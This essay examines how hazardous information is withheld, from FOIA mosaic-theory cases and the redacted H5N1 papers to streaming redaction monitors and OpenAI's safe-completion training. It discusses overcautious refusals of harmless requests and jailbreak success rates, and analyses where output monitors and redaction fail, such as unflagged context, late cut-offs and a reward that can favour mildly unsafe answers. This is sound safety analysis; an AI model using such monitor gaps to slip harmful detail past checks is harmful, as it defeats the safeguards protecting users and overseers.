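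The last two premises are also in tension. An adversary who already knows more may gain more from one additional item, but is also more likely to manage without it. A reader with only the second pay average learns nobody's salary. A reader who also has the first can calculate the leaver's pay, while a colleague who has seen the leaver's payslip needs neither average. Withholding the second average stops only the reader who has the first and hasn't seen the payslip. An agency using the mosaic theory is in effect claiming that its adversary is in that reader's position, and it seldom has the evidence to know.

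A defender of secrecy can reasonably reply that delay is valuable even if prevention is impossible. A weapons programme would need some time to repeat Morland's research, and someone less persistent than Morland might give up. This is a better argument for withholding a finished synthesis than for withholding one of the facts in it, because the synthesis spares the reader most of the work. If the agency relied on this argument, it would have to estimate the length of the delay and compare that with what the public loses, and the answer could differ greatly between a bomb design and the name of a university.

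### Can a judge test the claim?

David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) is the best-known criticism of how the government uses the theory. Pozen, then a law student at Yale, considered the theory "essentially valid" but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable", conflicted with the text and purpose of the Freedom of Information Act, and invited abuse. Agencies had begun asserting the theory more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he wanted judges to examine their claims more closely, although precedent was against him.

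The charge that the theory can justify withholding almost anything resembles Marshall's complaint about telephone books. Any fact could be the last one someone needs to work out a secret, so an agency can always find another fact to withhold. An AI developer that refused to provide every such fact would block a great many harmless requests.

A more serious charge is that courts cannot test the theory, and *Halkin* gives an example. The plaintiffs pointed out that the government had already admitted, in another lawsuit, to acquiring six of one man's communications, and argued that this admission had not harmed national security. A court is unlikely to get a much better test of the theory, but the D.C. Circuit decided that the earlier admission did not matter because the government could disclose such facts in one case and withhold them in another. It is hard to think what evidence would have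 changed the result, since harm would have confirmed the theory and the apparent lack of harm did not count against it.

The government replies that judges cannot see what adversaries already know. The Fourth Circuit had made this point in *Marchetti*, and in *Sims* the Supreme Court said that the CIA's director must be familiar with "the whole picture", as judges are not. It added that even explaining why something must stay secret could give a foreign agency useful information. Both points have merit. For example, a judge who orders the release of a university's name may not know that a foreign service already has a list of its visiting researchers.

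But the agency also has only a partial view of what its adversaries know. The reply shows that a judge who overrules the agency might be wrong, but it gives no reason to think that the agency is usually right. Judges can also address the worry about explanations by reading them in private, as they did in *Halkin*. The three appeals judges found that the government's secret affidavits strengthened its case. Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, read them and reached the opposite conclusion, accusing his colleagues of the "willing suspension of disbelief". He thought the extensive public disclosures about the telegram programme had undermined the claim that a simple yes or no would be dangerous. The trial judge, who had heard secret testimony from the NSA, had not been convinced about the telegrams either.

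So judges were able to examine the claim, and they disagreed about how far to trust the agency making it. A stricter court could borrow from the compilation rule and ask the agency to name the relationship the item would reveal. It could also ask who is likely to hold the other pieces and which are already public. The agency could answer in secret and might still be wrong about its adversaries, but the judge would have specific answers to check.

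Review inside the executive branch is slow. The interagency panel that hears final appeals over classification has more than 1,200 cases waiting, according to ISOO, more than half because an agency missed a deadline to respond. The Pentagon has asked Congress for broad new authority to withhold unclassified records, as CBS reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). The Pentagon might not need a mosaic argument for records covered by that authority.

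## Withholding methods from hazardous research papers

Scientists normally publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two teams of virologists to publish their findings without their methods, but it changed its mind within four months. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication, so it could only try to persuade the teams.

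The teams were studying H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

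The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, advises the US government on biological research that could be misused. Eight of its members began receiving the manuscripts by courier on 12 October 2011 and were ordered to destroy them after the review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

### Publishing the result without the method

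The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The authors received the recommendation on 1 December and disagreed with it but sent *Science* a revised version, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December.

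Board members explained their reasons on 31 January 2012, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be unusually great, and feared that the details would help some person, organisation or government to develop similar viruses. But they wanted everyone to hear the basic result, that H5N1 could become able to spread among mammals. Nobody had known this before the experiments, and health authorities could now prepare for it to happen naturally.

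According to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the board also feared that an accidental release would become more likely if more laboratories took up the work. Redaction would have reduced this risk only if few laboratories obtained the missing details, and those best placed to obtain them legitimately were the most likely to continue the research.

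The board had only one earlier case to draw on, from 2005, when it quickly supported publishing government scientists' work on recreating the 1918 flu virus (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, *Restricted Science*, 2014).

### Who would get the missing details?

The details in the full papers could help laboratories that monitor flu viruses recognise a dangerous strain. The US government therefore said in December that it was working on a secure way to give the information to people with a legitimate need. On 20 January the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, to allow time for discussion.

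The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Some had been directly involved in the research or its review, and others came from countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both the full and the redacted manuscripts. They then discussed who should be allowed to see the missing parts, which organisation would decide, how to send the information safely, and whether recipients could keep it confidential.

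They found no arrangement that anyone could set up in time. The laboratories that needed the details were scattered around the world, so a system for sharing them would have had to comply with many countries' laws. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* mentions that people had cited US and Dutch restrictions on exporting sensitive information as one obstacle. The meeting's participants concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers but accepted that other research might need such a system in future.

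Withholding the methods also posed a diplomatic problem. The researchers had obtained their original viruses through a WHO network, to which countries contribute samples from their outbreaks. Under an agreement adopted in 2011, those countries could expect to share in the benefits of research on flu viruses with pandemic potential. A government that had supplied samples could reasonably object if an American committee decided whether its scientists could read the results.

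### The vote in March

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the spread of the virus. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the details might improve monitoring of natural outbreaks, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation that this monitoring relied on.

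The six dissenters called Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". His altered viruses seemed to them as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted that the details would soon help with monitoring, since the virus might evolve differently in nature, and laboratories looking for the wrong changes might miss those that mattered. All 18 voting members had access to the same manuscript and presentations, but they disagreed about how dangerous the manuscript's contents were.

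The majority still wanted to keep some information out of print, though the reversal is sometimes described as a defeat for redaction. The majority said that Fouchier's paper should not include anything further that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. Practical difficulties also influenced the vote. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction could not work because there was no good international system for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on".

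The government accepted the board's advice in April (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). The Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June.

Both the majority and minority on the board said the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The majority expected more research of this kind "in the very near future".

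### Tiered access in 2025

Thirteen years later, *Science* published a study whose sensitive parts were available only on application. Companies that make DNA to order screen for sequences that could be used to produce something dangerous. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that AI tools could redesign toxins and other hazardous proteins so that the screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's developers on fixes that greatly improved detection. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) notes that nobody made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

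Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that the first fix took a week or two, but deciding what to publish took another year and a half to two years. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a leader of the project, says in the same podcast that the journal's peer reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce the work.

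The study's team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Tessa Alexanian, the organisation's technical lead and a co-author of the study, told Microsoft Research that applicants need a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS gives refused applicants its reasons, which they can contest. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

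Alexanian described three tiers of restricted material. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the third contains the team's code. The paper and a supplement are public, and the study's web page, *The Paraphrase Project*, links to both. The team made more information public than it had in a draft released in December 2024. For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would change the risk, given what anyone could already find or build.

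Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how the scheme is supposed to last. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run it permanently. The rules provide for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. These arrangements answer several questions the Geneva meeting left open, including who would do the work and who would pay for it.

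IBBIS also had an easier task. In 2012 the people who needed the missing details included health laboratories in many countries, some of which were dealing with H5N1 outbreaks. By 2025 the screening companies already had their fixes, so most could protect themselves without applying for the restricted files. Those files were mainly for researchers who wanted to check the study or build better screening tools, and they could wait for a committee's decision.

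The scheme does not remove the old worry about confidentiality. A non-disclosure agreement may deter a recipient from sharing a file, but IBBIS cannot retrieve a leaked file.

### Later use

The same arrangement covers a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, published in July 2026. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues describe its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and direct readers to IBBIS for access. This shows that the scheme still suited its designers nine months later, but because most of the team had worked on the first study, it is not yet evidence of wider adoption. However, Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other researchers.

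Other organisations have adopted or proposed parts of the idea. Where authors cannot openly share code because of possible misuse, PLOS Biology's *Code availability* policy recommends a repository with controlled access. If that is impossible, the journal wants a third party, such as an institutional committee, to handle requests, and does not accept the authors as the only contacts. Authors may have personal reasons to refuse a rival or a critic. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published in January 2026, proposes tiers of access to the AI tools themselves, with restrictions based on each tool's risk. Restricted release could also suit a set of hazardous questions for testing language models.

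### How much does deletion slow anyone down?

The case for deleting methods is that a malicious reader would have to spend time and money working them out, and might fail. The main reply, in the report of the Geneva meeting, is that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing from the flu papers, because the research had not used new methods. The NSABB agreed in March that both teams had used well-known techniques.

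That reply is plausible, but the meeting was a poor test of it. The participants had read the full manuscripts as well as the redacted ones, and a gap looks easier to fill when the reader already knows what was removed. A better test would have asked qualified scientists who had seen only the redacted versions. The board's contrary view, that the details would help someone misuse the research, also rested on expert judgment rather than a measurement of how much time they would save a reader.

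Even if the experts in Geneva were right about themselves, many people who might want to misuse the papers would have had less training, and might have been unable to use even the full papers. The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued in December 2011, as quoted in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, that Fouchier's finding "doesn’t enable anything except more experiments". He also warned that restricting the paper would exclude little-known scientists who might bring a fresh approach. Deletion is most useful against readers who could carry out a method but could not work it out themselves. Neither the board nor the Geneva meeting estimated how many such readers there were.

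Another objection is that the result alone helps a malicious reader, however carefully an editor removes the method. Suppose a chess column prints a position with the caption "White to play and mate in three". Readers now know that a solution exists and roughly how long it is, so they keep looking, even though the caption gives none of the moves. A player who reached the same position in a game might never notice that a forced mate was available.

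The flu research had a similar effect. Before 2011, anyone who wanted to make H5N1 spread between mammals risked spending years on something impossible. After the announcement, they knew that two teams had succeeded. Redacting the papers could not have removed that knowledge, and the board did not want it to, because it wanted to warn health authorities of the same fact.

This objection applies most strongly to a capable laboratory that had held back because it doubted the project would work. It is much weaker for an amateur, who would still lack the skills and equipment. The board members' statement that the question had been open supports the view that the result was informative, but it does not show that anyone with bad intentions had been waiting for the answer.

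Wittmann's team avoided this problem by keeping both the result and the method secret until the screening companies had installed their fixes. By the time the public learned that the software could miss redesigned toxins, the fixes had largely removed the weakness. The virologists could not do the same, because H5N1 had no comparable fix and keeping the result secret would have left health authorities without the warning.

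The team's case for restricting the remaining files is modest. Alexanian said only that the files might make a malicious person's work easier, since that person could set up the open-source tools without them. This was also the best argument for withholding Morland's finished article, and the team likewise did not measure how much work its restrictions would add for an attacker.

A chatbot's general answer may also confirm that something is possible, even without operational detail. Unlike the reader of a redacted paper, the chatbot's user can then ask a follow-up question.

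## Deleting unsafe words from a model's answer as it is written

A system that redacts a chatbot's answer as it is written has to decide what to remove almost instantly, often before the model has written the next word. *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described an early system of this kind, intended as an alternative to refusal. Refusal withholds the harmless parts of an answer along with the dangerous ones, and sometimes blocks a request that is entirely harmless. The paper gives the example of a model that refuses to help with a "killer slideshow" because it takes "killer" literally.

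As a language model writes each token (a word or part of one), it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal state, that represent the text so far. HiddenGuard reads these numbers late in the computation and leaves the model unchanged.

The system has two parts, a detector and a router. The detector, which the team calls an activator, checks the model's internal state for signs that the answer is becoming harmful. While its signal stays below a threshold, every token goes straight to the user. Once the signal passes the threshold, the router gives each new token a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and the user sees a redaction marker in place of any token that scores too high. The team needed the router because the detector's readings for harmful and harmless tokens overlapped too much to pick out individual words.

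HiddenGuard shows the reader a marker in place of each deleted token but keeps the original token in the text that the model continues from, so the model writes the rest of the answer as if nothing were missing. This keeps the answer fluent, but later sentences may explain or build on the deleted words. Because the published procedure prints one marker per token, a reader can also count the missing tokens, much as the width of the black mark in the President's Daily Brief limited which words could fit. Printing a single marker for the whole gap would hide the number of tokens, but clues in later sentences are much harder to remove.

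To train the system, the team collected harmful answers from models without the usual safety training. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark passages as harmful, then refined the boundaries and turned the marks into a yes-or-no label for every token. This produced 4,993 entries, 999 of them for testing. The training data also included an equal number of harmless conversations, some with requests that only sound dangerous, so that the system would learn to leave them unchanged.

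### What an F1 score above 90% measures

Mei and colleagues report that HiddenGuard detects and redacts harmful content with an *F1 score* above 90%. F1 combines *precision*, the share of redacted material that is labelled harmful, and *recall*, the share of material labelled harmful that the system redacted. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. If the labels mark 10 tokens as harmful and the system redacts 12, including 9 of those 10, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9, and its F1 is about 0.82.

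The headline figure is based on a lenient criterion, under which a harmful passage counted as successfully redacted if the system removed at least 90% of it. When the system had to remove the whole passage, the scores fell below 0.9 for all three models tested.

| Model | F1, at least 90% of the passage removed | F1, whole passage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.907 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.901 | 0.860 |
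| Mistral 7B | 0.963 | 0.849 |

The last figure for Mistral is probably a mistake. The paper gives a precision of 0.930 and a recall of 0.869 for the same test, which would make the F1 about 0.898.

Both versions of the score measure how closely the system reproduces the labels, not what a reader can do with the remaining text. Suppose a filter has to hide one sentence in the plan for a treasure hunt: "We hid the children's prize under the old apple tree." A system that deletes nine of the ten words and leaves "apple" passes the 90% test. If it deletes all ten, it gets a perfect score, even if the next sentence, which nobody labelled, hints at the hiding place by mentioning wasps on the fallen fruit.

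The team has little evidence that the remaining text is safe. It chose the 90% threshold because volunteers "consistently agreed" that a harmful passage was sufficiently neutralised once 90% of it was deleted. In describing the test, the team does not report how many volunteers took part or what expertise they had. Volunteers who did not know the subject could easily have overlooked a remaining word that an expert would find useful.

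The team also tested direct requests for harmful help and four kinds of jailbreak. On Llama 3, these attacks succeeded between 11.6% and 40.0% of the time against ordinary refusal training, and between 0.9% and 6.8% of the time against HiddenGuard. If the automated judges scored the answers after redaction, this test comes closer to measuring whether the remaining text is harmful. But they scored each answer only yes or no, and an answer that no longer completes the forbidden task may still contain much of the useful background.

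Two years later, *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) still scored redaction in much the same way. The paper presents a model that removes private information according to written rules. It measures recall as the share of tokens removed by human annotators that the model also removed.

### Harm that no single token contains

Mei and colleagues themselves argue that scoring tokens separately cannot catch every harmful sentence. If a filter gives the tokens in a sentence the scores r₁ to rₙ, it has to combine them with some formula g to judge the sentence. They claim that no such formula matches the true probability of harm:

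P(harmful | sentence) ≠ g(r₁, …, rₙ)

The paper states this without proving it, but a simple example shows why it is true of a filter that scores each word in isolation. If "dog" and "man" both score zero, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same sequence of scores, so no formula based on those scores can distinguish them.

HiddenGuard partly answers this objection because its detector responds to the text as a whole and its router can take neighbouring tokens into account. However, the paper's router formula uses tokens on both sides of the one it is scoring, and the later ones do not exist yet while the answer is being written. The detector also only switches the router on, and the router deletes only individual tokens that score above the threshold. If a passage is dangerous only as a whole, the system could enter its redaction mode and delete nothing.

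### Stopping the answer instead

A simpler response to a harmful answer is to cut it off, as the Streaming Content Monitor does (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025, *From Judgment to Interference*). Like HaloGuard, it scores tokens as they appear, and it stops the answer once it has counted a set number of harmful ones. The user loses any harmless material that would have followed, but the model never writes the later sentences that might have revealed a deleted passage.

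The team trained the monitor on about 29,000 annotated exchanges, each consisting of a request and a model's answer. Nearly 13,000 of the answers were harmful. The researchers first tried two ways of finding the harmful words in these answers, including asking a strong language model, but judged that neither gave reasonable labels. They settled on a rule of thumb, using a language model to label each sentence as harmful or benign and then marking the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences.

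This rule is crude, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtler kinds of harm. In the treasure-hunt sentence, it would mark "hid", "prize" and "tree" but leave "under". Missing that word matters little for a monitor that only decides when to stop an answer, but it would matter more for a system that used the same labels for redaction, because small words can be informative, as "an" was in the Daily Brief.

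The monitor also learned to predict whether the complete answer would be harmful, which helps it judge an unfinished one. Ordinary classifiers judge unfinished answers badly. When the team trained one on complete answers and then used it on answers as they were being written, its largest version wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless ones, compared with 2.3% for the monitor of the same size. Many of the harmless answers in the test were replies to harmful requests, so neither figure is an estimate of the rate of false blocks on ordinary traffic.

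Across its three sizes, the monitor had F1 scores between 0.956 and 0.979. These scores measure how well it separates harmful answers from harmless ones as a whole, but not how well it locates the dangerous words within them. It missed between 2% and 5% of the harmful answers, which a user would have received in full.

On average, the monitor stopped an answer after reading 18% of it. If the service shows words as they are generated, the user has seen that 18% too, or about 90 words of a 500-word answer. The monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. In the worst case, it reacted only at the end of the answer.

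How much a user learns from that first part depends on how the answer begins. One answer in the study opens by describing an activity as illegal and damaging, and offers instructions only after the word "However". Cutting the answer off at that word would leave a malicious user with almost nothing useful. An answer that opens with its main point could reveal more in its first sentence than in the rest. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the answers in the team's data, so a service cannot assume that the opening is usually safe.

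A service can make the monitor stop an answer sooner by lowering the number of harmful tokens it allows. In tests with limits of up to ten, the strictest settings caught about 99% of harmful answers, but about 16% of the answers they stopped were harmless. The most lenient settings caught about 91% of harmful answers, and about 2% of the answers they stopped were harmless.

### How privacy researchers test what remains

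Researchers who remove private details from documents have gone further in testing what a reader can still learn. For *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million medical notes, legal documents, messages and other records about invented people. They then told language models to remove or blur particular details in some of these records, and checked the results for three kinds of leak.

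A *direct leak* means that the detail is still in the cleaned text word for word. If it isn't, a second language model reads the cleaned text and guesses the detail. An exact match is an *inference leak*. An inexact guess is a *proximity leak* if it is at least as close to the truth as the same model's guess from the original document. In the treasure hunt, a direct leak could be the words "apple tree" left in place, an inference leak could be a correct guess from the fallen fruit, and a proximity leak could be a guess such as "the tree with the apples".

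OpenAI's o3 was the best of the tested models at removing individual details. It removed 91.5% of them in the easier of two test sets, but about a quarter of its records still leaked at least one. The easier set contained only records that the researchers' own method had cleaned perfectly. On the harder set, where that method had failed, no model fully cleaned more than about 16% of the records.

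Direct leaks were the most common kind for every model, making up 54% to 82% of the total, so the models often failed at the part of the task that needs no subtle reasoning. But a test that checked only for the original words would have missed the other leaks, which were about 40% of o3's total. Similarly, *Facts Without Rules* (2026) used a redaction step that removed listed phrases from messages between AI agents. This reduced word-for-word leaks to zero in 288 cases, but a manual check of high-risk messages found that some still gave away the meaning.

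In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested the remaining text most directly. They took 514 real documents, mostly corporate and government emails, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could learn or infer from them. For example, a reader might infer that someone who attended a company's meeting works there. After redaction, a language model judged whether a reader could still infer each fact. In checks against known answers, it was wrong less than 3% of the time.

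Much sensitive information can survive when a system deletes words but leaves the sentences around them. Deleting sensitive words and phrases removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on which of 11 models chose the words, and preserved 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. Rewriting the text worked better, but the most thorough version, in which a model rewrote its own output a second time, preserved only 37.6% of the harmless facts while removing 80.9% of the sensitive ones. The deletion method relied on keywords, so a context-aware system like HiddenGuard might do better.

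Jeon and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles redacting an answer as it appears. They gave a small model each document in pieces and made it redact each piece before seeing the next. It removed 55.2% of the sensitive facts, compared with 64.1% when it saw the whole document at once. They attribute the drop to passages that only later text reveals as sensitive. That is plausible, but the model also preserved more of the harmless facts when it worked in pieces, so it may simply have redacted less text overall.

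### Finding the passage and knowing the reader

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (October 2026), Ogundoyin and Ikram examined groups of AI agents that pass information to one another while working on a task. One agent may be allowed to see a patient's diagnosis while another is not. Their system looks for protected details in each message, checks where possible whether the recipient is allowed to see them, and removes or disguises only those the recipient is not allowed to see. They compared it with blanket redaction, which removes every protected detail it finds.

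| Method | Protected details that still reached an unauthorised recipient | Authorised disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Selective method | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |

The selective method therefore leaked slightly more and preserved far more of the information that recipients were entitled to. The preservation result is less certain than the leakage result because it rests on only 303 authorised disclosures, and the difference came mainly from 10 of the 405 test scenarios. The paper also reports that no authorised disclosures survived when nothing was redacted, which is hard to understand.

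The two methods leaked similar amounts because neither could remove details it had not detected. Under the selective method, 95.5% of the leaked details had never been detected. Details that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies, leaked most often, at 55.7%, compared with 23.3% for details with a recognisable format, such as account numbers.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether someone could reconstruct a protected detail from messages that did not disclose it, and found no cases in 179,098 checks. Readers could infer a great deal in RedacBench, but it tested documents that had contained the sensitive facts until a model redacted them, whereas Ogundoyin and Ikram's messages had never disclosed the detail. A redacted document is more likely to have clues around the gap, so RedacBench is the better guide to what happens when a system cuts passages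 out of an answer.

### From private facts to hazardous knowledge

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly measured how harmful hazardous answers remain after span-level redaction. Mahato's study of biology assistants came closest in subject, but none of its automated judges proved reliable enough. RedacBench came closest in method, but it concerns private and confidential facts.

Some of the privacy results should carry over to hazardous answers, since a redaction system there also cannot delete a passage it fails to detect. Detection may be harder than it is for most private details because a dangerous explanation, like a diagnosis and unlike an account number, has no fixed format. A system that works token by token will also lack the later context that Jeon and colleagues think their model needed.

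The tests carry over less well because they measure whether a reader can recover the deleted words. Suppose a filter deletes "baking powder" from a cake recipe. A baker can still make the cake with self-raising flour, without recovering the missing words, while a beginner might guess them correctly and still fail to make the cake. A test modelled on Privasis would therefore miss the baker's success and count the beginner's guess as a leak. It would also treat one leaked detail as a failure of the whole redaction. That is sensible for a patient's name, but one remaining step of a long procedure may be useless by itself.

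A guesser may also recover deleted words from what it already knows. Nobody could name one of the invented patients in Privasis without a clue from the text, but a language model that has read thousands of cake recipes could suggest baking powder without seeing this one. Much scientific knowledge is similarly available elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues mention a version of this problem, that their judge might have seen the emails during training. A test of hazardous answers would therefore need a baseline of guesses made without the redacted answer, as uplift studies need a baseline.

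Researchers would also have to check the judge's ratings against human ratings. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) studied models that leave out text they expect readers to be able to restore. Human-checked results showed that many of these omissions had lost content or damaged the form of the answer. An automated judge that had passed its initial checks rated about nine in ten of the damaging omissions as recoverable and barely distinguished them from acceptable ones. The judge was a small model and the omitted text was not dangerous, but in a safety test the same error would make a redaction look less effective than it was, and the opposite error would hide real harm.

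The advantage of selective redaction is the hardest result to transfer to public chatbots. Ogundoyin and Ikram's system could preserve authorised disclosures because it often had information about which agent would receive a message and what that agent was allowed to see. A public chatbot rarely has the information to distinguish a locksmith asking about locks from a burglar. Unless the provider verifies its users, as IBBIS does for the restricted protein data, it has to send both the same redacted answer.

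## Giving a general answer instead of a detailed one

A developer can also train a model to leave out dangerous detail from the start. The answer then has no gap for a reader to fill and no later sentence that builds on a deleted one. OpenAI introduced a method of this kind, called *safe completion*, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists "refusal or safe completion" as the alternatives to following a harmful instruction (OpenAI, 2025).

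The older training taught models either to answer in full or to refuse, depending on how malicious a request seemed. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o3 fully answered one potentially dangerous technical question when it was worded neutrally, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly. People with bad intentions could therefore get help by not revealing them, while an honest person could be refused for wording a question clumsily.

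### How the training works

OpenAI first changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old version required the model to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice or instructions. The new one restricts answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may now describe car thieves' best-known methods in broad terms, but may not give targeted or highly actionable help. If the user states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse to give even general information.

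In the first of two training stages, a model receives a request with the relevant rules, reasons about them and writes an answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The team then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. These examples teach it three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. If a subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives a safe completion, which is general guidance without operational detail. If even a partial answer would be unsafe, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests a constructive alternative.

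The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Two grading models score each answer between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and the other for helpfulness (h). The reward r is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a good alternative or a clear explanation of the refusal. Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars, and the graders give these invented scores:

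| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed method | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The overview gets the highest reward, and the bare refusal gets hardly more than the detailed method. But because the formula multiplies the two scores, it can favour a mildly unsafe answer. If the safety grader gave the detailed method 0.7, its reward would be 0.63, which is higher than the overview's. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to help as much as possible while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but a strict rule would give every violation a reward of zero.

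The method therefore relies on the safety grader to penalise dangerous detail heavily. The grader receives only the prompt and the final answer, so it does not penalise an answer for being useful when combined with answers from other conversations.

### Tests against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Those two also differed in design, training data and general ability, so a difference between their results may have causes other than safety training.

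The team took about 9,000 anonymised prompts on safety-related subjects from real ChatGPT use, and about two-thirds of them concerned illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. An automated grader sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and scored the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the team thinks the extra failures were probably mild. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more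 helpful on all three kinds.

Much of the gain of more than a point on malicious prompts comes from the scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that teaches the user something about safety scores 2, and a useful alternative scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two without helping with the request. Some of these prompts may also have come from honest users, because the grader tended to label doubtful cases as malicious.

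Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, with three to five people judging each comparison. They did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written which answer.

| Pair | Training | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
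| o3 | Refusal | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The reviewers' safety ratings are a useful check because they do not depend on OpenAI's definition of a safe answer. But the team chose reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, so, like the volunteers who judged HiddenGuard's redactions, they could have missed a detail that only a specialist would find useful.

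Their preference for the more helpful answers is weaker evidence. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 participants harmless or malicious motives for asking a question and showed them various responses. General information without actionable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. However, participants liked full answers best, even when assigned a malicious motive. Zheng and colleagues also made their general answers deliberately vague without saying that anything was missing, whereas OpenAI's reward gives credit for a transparent refusal.

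### How harmful the remaining failures were

An unsafe answer might contain one sentence too many or a complete set of instructions. Yuan and colleagues had another automated grader rate the harm in the unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. This grader did not see the policy either. In both pairs, it rated the safe-completion model's unsafe answers as less harmful.

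A model could produce that result by adding many mild failures to the same number of serious ones. The team also calculated the ratings as a share of all answers, including safe ones, and again found a shift from more to less severe failures, so extra mild failures cannot be the whole explanation.

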